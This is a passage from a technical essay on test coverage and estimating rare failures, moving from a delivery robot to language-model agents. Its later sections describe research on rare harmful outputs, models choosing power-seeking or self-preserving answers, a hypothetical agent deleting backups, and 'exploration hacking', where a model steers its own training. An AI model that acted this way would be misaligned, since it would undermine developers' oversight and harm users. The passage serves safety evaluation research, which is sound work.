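The 3/n bound applies to the failure rate averaged over all deliveries, so the robot could still fail every time in some unseen cell, as long as that cell is rare enough. The missing mass is the share of deliveries that fall in unseen cells, estimated here at about 0.4%. If the robot can recognise unfamiliar cells and stop in them, the tester can expect it to abandon about that share of its deliveries. If unseen cells became ten times as common, they would make up about 4% of deliveries, with no test results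 for any of them.

Both the missing mass and its estimate depend on how the tester defines the cells. If she treats every camera image as a separate cell, all 10,000 episodes are probably unique and the estimate is 100%. If she puts all deliveries in one cell, the estimate is zero. Both estimates are valid, but they measure different things. Because a tester can get a low figure by merging cells, she should choose them before she sees the results. If the icy and dry versions of a street share a cell, the missing mass can be close to zero even though no test has included ice. The 3/n bound doesn't depend on how the cells are defined.

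Many episodes also pass through more than one cell. Böhme has a separate model for inputs that belong to several species, such as an input that runs many lines of code. A simple way to handle this for the robot is to count the episodes that entered at least one cell no other episode entered. If a single strange delivery accounts for all 40 cells entered only once, the estimate is 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) instead of 0.4%.

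### Why steps are not independent samples

Because a delivery can take thousands of steps, counting steps instead of episodes can overstate the evidence. Suppose each ledge crossing takes ten steps and the ice is equally slippery throughout a crossing. Thirty clean crossings contain 300 clean steps, but the later steps in each crossing add little evidence. The sample size is closer to 30 than to 300, so the bound on falls per crossing is 9.5%, not 1%. Kalra and Paddock make a similar simplification by treating each mile as a separate trial. If dangerous miles tend to occur together, for example during a storm, a clean record is weaker evidence than their formula implies.

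The Good–Turing estimate can be even further off. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) illustrates this with a process that usually stays where it is and occasionally jumps to a random state. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely states and the process jumps about once every ten steps. After 1,000 steps it has visited about 100 states, so the missing mass is about 99%. But it usually stays in a state for several steps, so only about ten states appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore about 10/1,000, or 1%.

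Their remedy is to leave out a window of neighbouring steps as well as the step itself. The *windowed Good–Turing estimate* is the share of steps whose state never appears τ or more steps earlier or later. Setting τ = 1 gives the ordinary estimate. In the example, τ = 50 gives about 98%, because the process rarely stays in one state for 50 steps.

The window has to be long enough for steps outside it to be nearly independent of the step in the middle. The relevant measure is the *mixing time*, which is roughly the number of steps after which the starting state has little influence on where the process is. Pananjady and colleagues assume a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They prove that, with a suitable window, the mean squared error is at most of the order of

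(T / n) · log(n / T),

where n is the number of steps and T is the mixing time. In effect, 10,000 steps with a mixing time of 100 are worth about as much as 100 independent samples, apart from the logarithm. The number of possible states does not appear in the formula. No method can do much better in the worst case, and if the log is shorter than the mixing time, no method works reliably at all.

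In simulations of a process that jumped at half its steps, the ordinary estimate did not improve with more data. A window of 4 was too short, but with a window of 8 the error fell steadily as the data grew. Pananjady and colleagues also tried the method on the words of *A Tale of Two Cities*, where each word depends on more than the previous word, and it worked well with every window they tested. They propose a way to choose the window from the data, but their proof does not cover that procedure.

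Another problem is that a sequence of cells may not be a Markov chain, even when the sequence of underlying states is. Whether the robot leaves the cell "icy street" at the next step may depend on its speed, which the cell does not record. *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2025) extends the method to any process in which the dependence between past and future fades exponentially with time. This includes some processes with a hidden state, such as the robot's speed.

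Nakul and colleagues also estimate the total probability of the cells seen once, of those seen twice, and so on up to the most frequent. They use a windowed estimate for rare cells and simple frequencies for common ones. A tester could use this to estimate how much time the robot spends in cells that her tests entered only once or twice, where a clean record is weak evidence. The guaranteed error shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1/6), so halving it takes about 64 times as much data.

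Both methods estimate shares of time in a process that runs continuously. If every delivery starts afresh from the depot, the tester can avoid the problem by counting each delivery as one sample.

### Tests that a search has chosen

Tests from a fuzz tester such as MDPFuzz break two of the conditions for the 3/n bound, because the tests are not independent and their mix of situations differs from the mix in service. Ten thousand clean tests might all derive from a few starts on dry streets, and so provide no evidence about the robot's behavior on ice. Fuzz testing can also overstate the failure rate, because a search for failures usually has a higher failure rate than the robot will have in service.

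The Good–Turing estimate seems less sensitive to this kind of search, at least in ordinary software. Böhme tested it by running AFL, a popular fuzz tester that uses the results of earlier inputs to choose new ones, on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates became more accurate as the number of tests grew, despite the biased sampling. He describes this evaluation as preliminary.

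Even an accurate estimate gives only the probability that the fuzz tester's next input will reveal something new. The robot's customers do not choose their addresses the way a fuzz tester chooses inputs, so the share of deliveries that will involve something new could be far higher or lower.

A search is still a good way to find falls so that engineers can fix them. Afterwards, the tester can freeze the policy and draw a fresh random sample to bound its failure rate. To bound the rate on the ledge at 1%, she needs 299 new crossings, all without a fall, under conditions that represent the ledge in service.

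## Estimating the chance of rare failures

A search can find a fall within a few tests, but it does not measure how often the robot will fall in service. Testing on random deliveries estimates that rate, but it may take tens of thousands of runs to produce even a few falls. With importance sampling, a tester can run dangerous situations more often than they occur in service and then correct the estimate for the difference.

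### Finding one failure and estimating a rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three tasks in testing machines such as cars and aircraft. *Falsification* means finding any disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that makes the system fail. *Most-likely failure analysis* means finding the most probable failure. *Failure probability estimation* means estimating how often the system will fail overall.

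To estimate how often a robot falls, a tester needs samples of every kind of fall, because her estimate will leave out any kind she misses. If she only wants to find one fall, she can keep testing the robot where it is most likely to fall until it does.

### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability that a delivery in service involves situation x, and let f(x) be the probability that the robot falls in it. The failure rate is

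P = Σ p(x) · f(x), summed over all situations x.

Suppose the tester draws her tests with different probabilities q(x). She counts each fall not as 1 but as its *importance weight*,

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

and divides the total by the number of tests. On average, the result is

Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · f(x) = Σ p(x) · f(x) = P.

The q(x) cancels, so the estimate is right on average for any choice of tests, as long as every situation in which the robot could fall in service has some chance of being tested. A situation with q(x) = 0 never contributes to the total.

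The ledge comes up in 1% of deliveries. If the tester uses half of 1,000 tests for ledge crossings, she weights each fall there by 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. If she sees ten falls in those 500 crossings and none elsewhere, she estimates the chance of a fall per delivery as 10 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 2 in 10,000. At that rate, she would expect 0.2 falls in 1,000 ordinary deliveries and would need 50,000 deliveries to expect ten.

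The choice of q affects how much the estimate varies between repetitions. The variance depends on the average squared contribution of a test, which is

Σ p(x)² · f(x) / q(x).

The variance of the importance-sampling estimate is smallest when the tester runs each situation x with probability q(x) proportional to p(x) · √f(x), where p(x) is the probability of that situation in service and f(x) is the chance that the robot falls in it. If the robot is 100 times as likely to fall in one situation as in another, the tester should run the first ten times as often, relative to how often each occurs in service. The method is difficult to use because the tester does not know f(x).

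### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict f(x). The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network is trained on existing episodes from the agent's training, when earlier versions failed more often. Its inputs are the starting situation, how far training had progressed and how much exploration noise the agent was using.

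The predictor was tested on two simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid body starts in a random standing pose and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. In the other, a car fails if it hits a wall on a randomly generated track. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent failed once every 110,000 episodes. A tester would therefore have to run more episodes than the agent was trained on to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

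To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. To estimate the failure rate, they drew poses at random and accepted each with a probability that rose with its predicted risk. They then ran the agent from the accepted poses and weighted the failures. The table gives the number of episodes for each task. For rate estimates, this is the number needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

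| Task | Random tests | Guided tests | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Humanoid: estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Driving: estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents, so the columns do not divide exactly.

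For the humanoid, a usable estimate takes about five times as many random tests as finding one failure, but about 450 times as many guided tests. To find one failure, the guided search can exploit the same weakness every time, however few of the failures that weakness accounts for. An estimate also requires testing poses with a modest risk, because there may be enough of them to cause most of the failures in service.

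A simpler method was to rerun the starting poses that had caused failures in training. This typically found a humanoid failure after about 10,000 episodes, but for one agent it never found any. That agent had learned to handle those poses but still had the underlying weakness, much as KataGo learned to defend against only some ring positions.

The predictor also helped choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the results gave no reason to prefer any one of those 36. Using the predictor to guide testing led to a version over three times as reliable as the one chosen through random testing. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so the last version would have been a poor choice. Uesato and colleagues point out that such failures are rare in training,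 so training does little to reduce them.

### When strong and weak agents fail differently

The predictor works only if weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability that is the product of two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where g depends on the situation and h on the version of the agent, θ. A weak agent provides many more failures from which to learn g. The predictor may get h badly wrong for the final agent, but this has no effect on which tests it selects, because multiplying every f(x) by the same number leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

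Real agents do not follow this formula exactly. Suppose the final delivery robot is faster than earlier versions and skids off a sharp bend that they took safely. The bend comes up once in 1,000 deliveries, and the robot falls there half the time. This adds 5 falls per 10,000 deliveries to the 2 on the ledge, so the true rate is 7 in 10,000. The predictor has learned that the bend is safe, so it selects the bend for only one test in 10,000.

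In 95% of test runs of 1,000, the tester sees no fall at the bend, and her estimate is about 2 in 10,000, less than a third of the true rate. In most of the remaining runs, she sees one fall there, with a weight of 0.001 / 0.0001 = 10, which raises her estimate by 100 in 10,000 and makes it far too high. The estimate is right on average, but she has only one run, so her figure will probably be too low. She can't detect this error from the scatter in her results, because when she sees no fall at the bend, the scatter comes entirely from falls on the ledge.

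Random tests would do better at the bend, with a 39% chance of at least one fall there in 1,000 deliveries. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and guided tests side by side and using the random estimate if the random tests produce several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. But 1,000 random deliveries would produce only 0.7 falls on average, so the tester would usually use the guided estimate.

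She could instead combine all the tests and calculate the weights from the mixture. If half the tests are random deliveries, no weight can be greater than 2, so a single unexpected fall can't distort the estimate as much. She could still miss the bend. If 500 random deliveries produce no failures, the zero-failure bound only limits the total rate to 0.6%, which is 30 times her estimate of 2 in 10,000, so believing the lower figure still requires trusting the predictor.

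Uesato and colleagues had good reason to trust their predictor because they had measured the true failure rates with 20 million random episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for the car. A tester who could run that many episodes would not need a predictor. They also note that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, and that their humanoid predictor gives higher probabilities for unfamiliar poses. These tendencies would not help at the bend, because it is familiar and used to be safe.

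Gaps in training coverage can cause the same problem. If training never reached the ledge, the predictor has no examples of falls there and may direct tests elsewhere.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. A search algorithm, which can be a reinforcement-learning agent, controls disturbances such as gusts, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. Corso and colleagues describe the algorithm's reward at each step as the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, with a penalty if the episode ends without a failure.

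Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best score goes to the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. Suppose one gust with probability 1/1,000 would push the robot off the ledge, and so would three weaker gusts in a row with probability 1/20 each. The three weaker gusts have a combined probability of 1/8,000 and a score of −9.0. The single gust has a score of −6.9, so it ranks higher in the search.

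Searching for the most likely failure helps in deciding what to repair first, since a search that ignores probability may return a bizarre accident that will never happen. But the most likely failure can account for very little of the failure rate. If 100 other failure sequences are each half as likely as the one the search found, together they add 50 times as much to the rate.

### Splitting a rare failure into steps

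*Multilevel splitting* estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose the robot can slide sideways on the ledge. One crossing in ten slides past a first line, one in ten of those slides past a second line, and one in ten of those ends in a fall. The probability of a fall per crossing is then

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

The tester simulates 300 crossings, and about 30 pass the first line. She saves the state of each one as it passes, starts 300 new runs from these saved states, and counts how many pass the second line. She then saves the states at the second line, starts another 300 runs from them, and counts how many end in a fall. If the runs were independent, these 900 runs would estimate the probability of a fall to within about 30%. Simulating only complete crossings would take about 11,000 of them to reach the same precision. The method needs a simulator that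 can restore saved states and has enough randomness afterwards for runs from the same state to behave differently.

It also needs a measure of progress towards failure. If the robot brakes and falls at once, there are no intermediate steps to measure. Uesato and colleagues rejected *subset simulation*, a classical method of this type, because their tests recorded only whether the agent failed, not how close it came.

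Splitting can also miss a kind of failure. Suppose one slide in 100 past the first line is unusually fast and always ends in a fall. Fast slides then cause about as many falls as slow ones. But there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 saved states is a fast slide, in which case the estimate will be about half the true rate.

### Dense reinforcement learning for vehicle tests

Importance sampling still requires someone to decide how traffic should behave in each test. In 2023, Shuo Feng and others introduced *dense reinforcement learning* to train the simulated cars around a self-driving car. According to Mcity, a vehicle-testing centre at the University of Michigan, the method removes the long periods when other road users behave as expected and keeps dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light.

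A crash may depend on only a few of the decisions in a drive. If ten steps out of 10,000 contributed to the crash, a standard learner also adjusts its behaviour at the other 9,990, which mostly adds noise. Feng's team therefore removed the uncritical states and joined the critical ones together. They tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban tracks while a computer simulated the traffic around it, and reported that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

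A tester can use importance weights to turn these crashes into a rate. Suppose a simulated car cuts in with probability 1/10 where a human driver would do so with probability 1/10,000. A crash that follows has a weight of 1/1,000. If the traffic behaves normally at all other moments, those moments have a weight of 1 and add no variation to the overall weight.

The weights are only accurate if the model of human driving is accurate. If drivers cut in ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimate of crashes from cut-ins will be ten times too low. The tester also has to identify the critical moments correctly. A crash that begins at a moment she considered harmless will be as rare in her tests as it is on the road, so she will probably miss it.

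### Testing the decisions that matter

A tester with a formal model of the environment can calculate where the robot's decisions affect safety. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, call this importance-driven testing. Their method calculates two probabilities of staying safe from every state. The optimistic one assumes that the agent takes the safest action wherever the tester has not yet checked its choice, and the pessimistic one assumes the most dangerous action. The importance of a state is the largest difference that an action can make to the optimistic probability:

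rank(s) = the maximum of e_opt(s, a) − e_opt(s, a′), over all actions a and a′.

The tester asks the policy what it would do in the highest-ranked states, fixes those actions in the model, and recalculates.

On the delivery robot's original route, the ledge has a rank of 1 because coasting is safe and braking causes a fall. Every other state has a rank of 0 because the robot can stay safe whatever it chooses there. The tester therefore checks the robot's choice at the ledge first. If the robot coasts, that one check proves it safe on the whole route.

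If the robot brakes, the tenth choice now has a rank of 1, because the right choice always leads to a fall and the wrong one stops the robot safely. The tester works backwards from there. If the robot makes every right choice and then brakes, she needs all eleven answers to prove that it falls from the usual start.

Pranger and colleagues tried this on a grid with slippery tiles around lava. The grid had 196 states, counting the directions the agent could face. After only 33 queries, the method had classified 145 states as safe and 51 as unsafe for a policy that had always started training in the same place. A second policy, trained from random starting states, was safe in every state from which safety was possible. The comparison is small, but it supports the idea that wider training coverage can remove dangerous gaps in a policy's behavior.

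As with a shield, the results hold only if the model is accurate. The calculation also requires a lot of computation when there are many states. For the Atari game Skiing, which has about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested 20% of each group, which reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five. They acknowledge that grouping can make the method miss unsafe behaviour, because it declares a whole group safe if every tested state passes.

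### Searching without a complete model

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, by Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, looks for decisive states by trying actions in the environment. The search follows one route until it reaches the goal or a failure. After each failure, it goes back and tries another action. It records *boundary states*, where the agent can still avoid failure but could take an action that makes failure unavoidable. The tester then puts the agent in or near these states, lets it act, and counts how often it fails. Tappler and colleagues used this method to test agents that play Super Mario Bros.

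If outcomes are random, the search has to repeat each action often enough to see the rare ones.

The order in which the search tries actions also affects which states it records. If it tries braking first on the ledge, the agent falls, so the search backtracks, tries coasting and records the ledge as a boundary state. If it tries coasting first, the agent reaches the goal and the search stops without finding that braking is dangerous, so the safety tests may leave out the ledge.

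*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, which searches for failures using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters and recombines promising episodes. STARLA trains a model to predict which episodes contain a failure and uses it to guide the search. On Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, it found significantly more failures than random testing with the same number of episodes. Both tasks are small, and STARLA works only with agents that choose from a fixed list of actions.

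STARLA groups states for which the agent's value estimates are similar. If d is the size of a group, two states s₁ and s₂ belong together when

⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉ for every action a,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that an agent with the same estimates in two states perceives them as the same. This makes the search more manageable, but it can hide a mistake in the agent's perception. Suppose the delivery robot has braked correctly at the first choice and has no experience of the rest of the route. In the simple three-parameter model of a network, its estimates on the icy ledge are the same as at the nine other untried points. STARLA would put all ten in one group, although braking causes a fall in only one of them.

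In his later thesis, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, Zolfagharian (2024) points out that no testing method can guarantee finding every violation, so he pairs STARLA with a monitor that predicts violations while the agent is in use.

### Combining model checking with a search

*Model checking* uses a formal model to calculate whether a system meets a requirement. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines model checking with a search for what the model has missed. The method groups recorded states into a graph that summarises the policy, and checks the graph with a program called Storm. The search then starts from the states with the highest estimated risk. A state is treated as familiar if five networks trained on the records agree closely about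 it, and the search alters familiar states to make them less so.

Le and colleagues tested this on two navigation tasks and a simulation of insulin dosing. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each. With a budget of 100 episodes, the search found 94 violations in one navigation task and 86 in the other, more than either of two competing searches found. For insulin dosing, a fuzz tester found the most violations (100), but they were much closer to the recorded data.

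These counts need some caution because the published algorithm records a violation when a learned network's risk estimate exceeds a threshold, even if no collision occurs. If the network overestimates risk, some of the 94 violations may be false alarms. Some of the altered states may also be impossible to reach in practice.

Even so, the search found violations that the model checking missed. Le and colleagues added a safety filter that switches to a more cautious policy when the estimated risk is high. With the filter, the model checker Storm found no violations in either navigation task, but the search found 63 in one and 57 in the other.

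The combined method also comes with a guarantee that it misses a violation with probability at most δ. The guarantee assumes that the risk network is accurate everywhere, that the five networks detect unfamiliar situations with probability at least 1 − δ, and that every dangerous path either appears in the graph or begins in a state that the graph marks as high-risk. If no recorded delivery reached the ledge, the graph does not contain it and may well mark the route there as safe. The proof also does not account for the limit of 100 episodes, so the search could run out of tests before reaching the ledge.

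## Coverage for language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Its developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text, a stage called *pre-training*. Most then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, receives a score for each and shifts towards responses that score well. This second stage follows the same loop as the delivery robot's training, because the model learns from the responses it happens to write. But nobody can list all of a language model's states, so developers and testers need another way to describe coverage.

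### When the state is a text

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, including the user's request, and the action is the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The environment only adds that token to the text, so all the randomness comes from the model. In a conversation, the next state also depends on the user's reply.

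Many language models now work as agents that use tools to run programs, edit files or open web pages. The state includes the condition of the files, tools and websites, and the action is the next tool call. The agent sees only what its tools return, so two different states can look identical to it. Suppose the delivery company uses such an agent to tidy its customer records. Deleting a folder would be harmless in a practice copy of the database but disastrous in the live one, and the agent may see the same list of folders in both.

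Counting visits doesn't work for language-model agents. If a model chooses among 100,000 tokens, it can write 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens, and any log contains practically none of them. Each state also contains its whole history, so two texts that differ early never become the same state. The branching route to 1,024 doors had the same structure, and its coverability coefficient equalled the number of final state-action pairs. For texts of 100 tokens and all possible policies, the coefficient is 10^500. An exploration bonus wouldn't help much either, because nearly every string of nonsense is new.

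Most of those texts don't matter, though, so researchers ask how much probability a model gives to a kind of response, such as correct answers or harmful ones.

### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use "coverage" for the probability that a pre-trained model gives to good responses. They start from a simple procedure called Best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It works only if at least one of the N is good. Their measure, the *coverage profile*, compares the model π̂ with a reference π that responds well:

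Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P( π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ),

where x is a request and y is a response drawn from the reference. This is the share of the reference's responses that the model writes at least N times less often than the reference does, so a low value is better.

Suppose the reference always answers a certain request with the same sentence asking for permission before deleting anything. The model writes that sentence once in 200 attempts on average, so the ratio is 200. At N = 100, the sentence counts as missing, and 100 attempts have a 39% chance of including it. At N = 1,000, it counts as covered, and the chance is over 99%.

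The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio of the same kind, so a single missing response makes it infinite. The coverage profile measures how often the ratio exceeds a limit. This makes it better for predicting average performance, but a rare danger may barely change it. If one request in 10,000 concerns the live database, a model's failure to ever give the right response to those requests adds at most 0.0001 to the coverage profile.

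Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N works well if and only if the coverage profile is good. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

Chen and colleagues' main result is that learning to predict the next token also tends to improve coverage. The usual measure of prediction error does not track coverage well. In a graph reasoning experiment, the models' predictions kept getting closer to the training data on average, while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage better predicted whether at least one of N attempts would succeed when N was large. Developers usually cannot calculate the coverage profile because it depends on the unknown probabilities behind the training text. Chen and colleagues propose substitutes for choosing between versions of a model. They assume that the training text itself covers the task.

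### Rewarding what the model almost never writes

Clay and colleagues tested the principle by rewarding models for writing a particular line from a film. The reward was *sparse*, meaning a response earned it only if it contained the exact line. Beforehand, they trained some copies of each model to write the line more often and others to avoid it. The table gives the share of 10,000 responses that contained the line before and after reinforcement learning.

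| Model | Unmodified: before, after | Taught the line: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00%, 0.00% | 42.8%, 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52%, 99.9% | 28.75%, 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48%, 10.0% | 14.04%, 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31%, 0.71% | 7.96%, 92.5% |

The copies trained to avoid the line stayed at 0.00%. The largest unmodified model also learned nothing, because it never wrote the line and so never received the reward. A model that writes the line 3.52% of the time needs about 84 responses for a 95% chance of writing it at least once, while a model that writes it 0.48% of the time needs about 620. Clay and colleagues say that Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely", although their table shows it rising to 10%.

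A problem from a mathematics competition presented a similar obstacle. An unmodified model solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training and 10.2% afterwards. Qwen2-7B had started at about the same level with the film line and learned it almost perfectly, so the starting probability can't fully explain the result. The mathematics figures are also less precise, since each comes from only 128 attempts.

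The model's success rate rose to 92.2% when it also earned credit for finding any of five parts of the solution. For the film line, a reward for similar wording raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate to nearly 50%. Giving the delivery robot a point for each right choice works in the same way. But the copy trained to avoid the correct answer still never solved the problem, even though it learned to earn partial credit. Clay and colleagues also had to know the solution before they could reward parts of it, so designers cannot use this method to teach a model to avoid a danger they haven't thought of.

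### Safe and harmful responses that training never samples

In the simplest form of this training, the average effect of a response y on an update is proportional to

π(y | x) · A(y),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes it and A(y) is how far its score is above or below average. If the model never writes a response, the score has no direct effect on it, however good or bad the response is.

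Training therefore does not reinforce a safe response that the model never produces. If the database agent never stops to ask for permission, it never receives the high score that asking would earn. Developers can address this by first training the model on examples, as Clay and colleagues did with the film line.

Training also does not penalise a harmful response that never comes up during training. Clay and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the same formula. Suppose the agent deletes the company's backups in one response out of 100,000. If training draws eight responses to each of 1,000 requests, there is a 92% chance that none of them deletes the backups. The training scores would then look perfect, but a million similar requests after deployment would lead to about ten deletions.

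Training on other responses can still raise or lower the probability of a deletion, because all responses depend on the same network parameters. Developers also commonly penalise a model for departing too far from its starting point, which helps keep its language fluent but may also preserve rare bad behaviours.

The choice of requests matters too, because each one acts as a starting state. Clay and colleagues trained the language model OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics requests. Its score on a mathematics test fell from 86% to about 32%, but its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three percentage points. With 10,000 varied requests, random rewards ruined all three scores. Training that never includes requests about live databases may similarly leave the agent's behaviour with those databases mostly unchanged.

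*Exploration Hacking* (2026) raises a further concern, that a language model may influence its own training by changing what it explores.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Testers have the same difficulty with responses they never see. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that a typical evaluation contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A thousand responses without a failure put the failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to three million failures in a billion queries.

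Their method uses the fact that a query can have a small chance of producing harm even if the tester sees a harmless response. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
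3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in service.

This forecast works if the highest scores follow a pattern that extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts for many distributions. If we write the riskiest query's probability as 10^(−k), then k shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the tenth riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a probability of 10^(−6) and the riskiest has 10^(−4). Here k falls by a third, from 6 to 4, so the riskiest of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%. For 100,000 queries, the forecast is about 1.7%.

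Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of up to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average, although the probabilities were mostly very small. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest.

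In most of these tests, the behaviour was writing one particular harmful text, because researchers can calculate the probability of a specific text without sampling any responses. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled many responses to each query and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

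Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers when developers gave it different standing instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. But the questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers acknowledge that the answers might not reflect what the model does in more open-ended situations.

The forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. If no test query mentions a live database, the ten riskiest scores contain no information about one. Attackers may also change their queries once they see what works. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment spans six. They expect the method to extend that far but did not test it.

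### Estimating the tail risk of one query

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) present a way to estimate, with less computation, the probability that a model will respond harmfully to a given query. They first showed that checking one response per query can miss harmful behavior, by putting 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When each model gave only its single default response, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random responses per request, Llama-3.1-8B had given at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them and Qwen2.5-7B to 63.9%. Even Olmo-3-7B, which had the best results, went from 0.3% to 17.9%.

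Drawing 10,000 responses to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw responses from an altered version of the model that gives harmful responses more often. This version should otherwise be as close to the original as possible, because large differences make the importance weights vary more. They therefore mix the two models' probabilities and can switch back to the original model after the first part of a response. They choose these settings automatically on a sample of the queries.

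The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It can estimate a harmful response's probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas 500 ordinary responses would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. However, the comparison leaves out queries for which 10,000 ordinary responses contained no harmful ones, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy for the rarest harmful responses.

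Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. These small changes in wording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest rewording. Ordinary sampling could check the higher estimate, but the lower one is far too small. A tester who puts all wordings of a request in one cell could therefore test a safe wording and miss a dangerous one, much as KataGo's training covered some ring positions but not others.

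Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This is a fairly easy test. If they split the rewordings individually at random, nearly every original request had versions in both groups, so the queries in the 70% closely resembled the ones they had measured.

The method needs access to the model's parameters, which outside testers often lack. It also relies on another language model to judge which responses are harmful, and that judge makes mistakes. The experiments cover single responses from models that do not reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues outline an extension to longer conversations, but it requires a model of how users reply. The extension also multiplies together the weights from all the turns, so an estimate for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls could vary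 enormously.

### Tasks longer than the tests

Tests of current agents also leave gaps that are easier to see. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks an agent can complete. It determines each task's length by timing people who do it, then fits a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

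In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) introduced that set of tasks in January, only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or longer, so even fewer exceeded 16 hours. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

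Task lengths are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) wrote that this uncertainty probably made the strongest models' horizons look too long. Under one approach, the horizons would be about 30% shorter, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new METR results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For example, when models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful.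 A computer could check success on all the earlier tasks, so longer tasks of the same kind would not have revealed this weakness.

### Tests that took place in a different state

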